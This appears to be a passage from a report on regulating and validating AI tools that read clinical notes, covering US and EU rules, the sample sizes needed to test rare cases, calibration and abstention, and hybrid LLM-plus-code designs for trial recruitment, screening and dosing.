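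The government is now withdrawing the model cards. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that officials cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The original proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes the final version as significantly scaled back, but *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that it still ends the model cards. The dates in ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) imply that most of the rule takes effect on December 27, 2026, and the rest on January 1, 2027. After that, a hospital that wants to know what data a tool was trained on will have to request that information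 in its contract.

### European rules and their new dates

In the European Union, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually counts as a medical device, and most such software must be assessed by an outside body. The Medical Device Regulation requires it to perform repeatably, reliably and as intended. A neural model can meet that standard, but an LLM that answers the same question differently from run to run may not be repeatable enough.

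The EU's AI Act adds duties for developers of devices that contain AI and need an outside assessment. They must make the devices transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it properly, and provide for human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy. These duties don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, was in force by late July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. Shumaker's *EU AI Act* names medical devices among those products.

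Even the 2028 date may not hold for medical software. The European Commission proposed a reform of the device rules in December 2025, and RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that a parliamentary committee largely kept the proposal. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the German TÜV association warns that the reform could remove medical devices from the AI Act. The association represents companies that test and certify products, so it has a commercial interest in keeping the requirements.

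None of these European or American rules requires a symbolic design, and the AI Act doesn't exempt symbolic systems as a group. Under its preamble, approaches that draw inferences from encoded knowledge are AI, but systems that only execute rules defined by people are not. A keyword list would probably fall outside the act and a parser like Taira and colleagues' might fall inside it, though either could still be a medical device.

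### How many rare cases a test needs

Regulators ask for evidence of performance, and a hospital worried about rare cases should ask for that evidence separately. Suppose a system has a true failure rate of p on one type of rare case. The chance that it gets all n test cases right is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

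p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A system that passes all 30 of its test cases could still have a failure rate of up to about 10%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases if the system fails none of them, 475 if it fails one, and 630 if it fails two.

Few systems, even good ones, will get a perfect score. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, would complete 300 cases without an error only 22% of the time. Developers who want a fair chance of passing therefore need a larger test than the minimum.

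Finding the cases is even harder. If a type of wording occurs in one note out of 1,000, a random sample needs about 300,000 notes to include 300 examples. An expert would need 4,500 to 9,000 hours to read them all at the speed the Taiwanese researchers estimated for labelling radiology reports. Rare diseases and rare combinations of facts would need separate samples. This requirement applies equally to symbolic systems and neural models, and no published test described so far comes close to meeting it for unusual wording.

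A targeted test set avoids most of this reading. Researchers can search an archive for notes that look unusual, such as those with words missing from every dictionary or those on which two systems disagree. They can also group notes by their rarest diagnosis code, as Yock and colleagues did, or ask doctors to write difficult examples.

Each method misses some cases. A search finds only notes that match its terms, so if the same people write the search terms and the rules under test, the rules will look better than they are. Dong and colleagues' seven sentences about family history, all found by keyword, had this problem. Researchers can check what a search missed by reading a random sample of the notes it skipped, but if the missed cases are very rare, the sample has to be large. Artificial notes contain only the oddities their writers thought of.

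The cases may also be less independent than they look. Suppose the 300 notes come from only 10 doctors, each with their own habits. If m is the number of notes per doctor and ρ measures how alike the system's results are on notes by the same doctor, the sample is worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent notes. With 30 notes per doctor and a ρ of 0.1, the 300 notes are worth about 77, and a perfect score shows only that the failure rate is below about 4%.

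One advantage of a symbolic system is that its rules can sometimes be tested on every possible input, although this applies only after the note has been read. For example, a program that applies the lung cancer screening criteria takes a patient's age, pack-years and years since quitting. If these are whole numbers up to 120, 200 and 80, there are about two million combinations, including every rare one. A computer can run them all in seconds and compare the answers with those of a second program written independently from the same guideline. The reading step still needs a statistical test, because nobody can list every sentence a doctor might write.

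### Abstention and calibrated confidence

A hospital that can't show a low enough failure rate may still be able to use a system that passes its doubtful cases to a person. This depends on the system's confidence being calibrated, which means that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Suppose a calibrated system reads 1,000 notes:

| Stated confidence | Notes | Expected errors |
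|---|---|---|
| 99% | 800 | 8 |
| 90% | 150 | 15 |
| 60% | 50 | 20 |

If staff check the 50 least certain notes, they can catch 20 of the 43 errors. Checking the next 150 as well catches 15 more and leaves 8 errors in the 800 unchecked notes, or 1%. If the system is overconfident and only 95% of the answers it gives with 99% confidence are right, those 800 notes contain 40 errors.

Calibration can also fail on rare cases without affecting the average. Suppose 20 of the 800 notes contain unusual wording, and the system misreads 8 of them but reads the other 780 notes correctly. Its accuracy across all 800 is still 99%, matching its stated confidence, but its accuracy on the unusual notes is only 60%. A developer has to check calibration on rare cases separately, which again requires enough of them to measure.

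The right threshold depends on the costs. If a mistake costs C and a review costs R, and the reviewer always finds the mistake, the system should pass on any case whose confidence p satisfies

(1 − p) × C > R

If a review costs $5 and a mistake costs $500, the system should answer without review only when it is at least 99% confident, but 90% is enough if a mistake costs $50. A symbolic system that abstains when its parser leaves words unexplained doesn't need a confidence score, but someone still has to measure how many errors abstaining catches.

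### Finding candidates for a trial

Suppose a trial needs 200 patients and a hospital has 50,000 records. An LLM flags 500 patients, of whom 300 qualify. Staff read those 500 records instead of all 50,000, rule out the patients who don't qualify, and still have more candidates than the trial needs. Eligible patients the LLM missed receive their usual care.

An LLM suits this population-level task well. It needs little development time, which matters because every trial has different criteria. Staff can check a record quickly using a quotation for each criterion, and they don't need a faithful account of how the model found the passage. Code can still apply simple criteria, such as an age limit, to structured fields.

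The hospital doesn't need 300 examples of every rare wording, but it should check whether the program tends to miss a particular kind of patient, such as those treated at one clinic, because the trial's results might not apply to people who were left out. For a trial on a rare disease, where missing even one candidate matters, staff could combine the lists from an LLM and a dictionary search and accept more false alarms.

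The American guidance has no example about trial recruitment. The closest example is a program that identifies patients who fit the approved use of a chemotherapy drug. The agency would exempt this program if clinicians can review the basis for its results.

### Flagging patients for lung cancer screening

When smoking history determines who is eligible for screening, a missed patient may lose the chance of an early diagnosis, and nobody will notice the omission. The eligibility criteria are explicit and change from time to time. These conditions favour a hybrid system in which an LLM extracts the packs per day, the years of smoking and the quitting date, with a quotation for each, and code calculates the pack-years and applies the current guideline. After any change to the guideline, a developer can rerun the code on the two million combinations of input values.

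In this task, the program can abstain with little harm because someone can phone the patient. If the date a patient quit smoking is missing and could change the answer, the program should flag it for follow-up. Its threshold can also be cautious, because a needless call does much less harm than a missed cancer.

The hospital should then audit the patients whom the program did not flag. If the program ruled out 20,000 people and a random sample of 300 contains no mistakes, the true error rate could still be close to 1%, or 200 people. Checking a second sample of patients with unusual notes would be a better use of the staff's time than enlarging the first.

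FDA's guidance lists reminders for preventive care, such as breast cancer screening, among the functions it would exempt from device regulation if they meet the fourth criterion. A reminder that shows the doctor the guideline, its date, the extracted facts and any missing ones should have a good chance of meeting it. A program that sends the recommendation straight to patients could lose that exemption, because the agency treats software that advises patients as a device.

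### Calculating a dose from a note

Suppose a nine-year-old needs 5 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight, and the doctor wrote "wt 70" in the note. If the doctor meant pounds, the child weighs about 32 kg and needs 160 mg. A program that assumes kilograms will calculate correctly from the wrong weight and recommend 350 mg, more than twice the right dose.

This task calls for the most restrictive design. Code should do the calculation, using the weight, kidney function and allergies from structured fields wherever they exist. If a value appears only in a note, an LLM may suggest it, but a clinician should confirm the value and its unit against the quotation each time. Only a few values matter, so confirming them takes seconds. The code should also check each value against the patient's age and earlier records. This check would flag a weight of 70 kg for this child but might miss a smaller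 error.

A statistical test alone could hardly justify letting an LLM work unsupervised on high-stakes clinical notes. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 on one rare type of note, a hospital would need about 3,000 examples without an error. If 1 note in 1,000 is of that type, a random sample would have to contain about three million notes to include that many examples.

A trace of its reasoning doesn't exempt a program from regulation. The FDA classifies an app that calculates insulin doses for patients as a device, partly because the decision is time-critical. The agency now tolerates some software that gives a single recommendation. A program that recommends the only appropriate dose to a doctor who has time to check it might qualify, if it shows its inputs and formula. When the note gives a weight without a unit and no other record shows which unit was meant, the program should return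 no dose.
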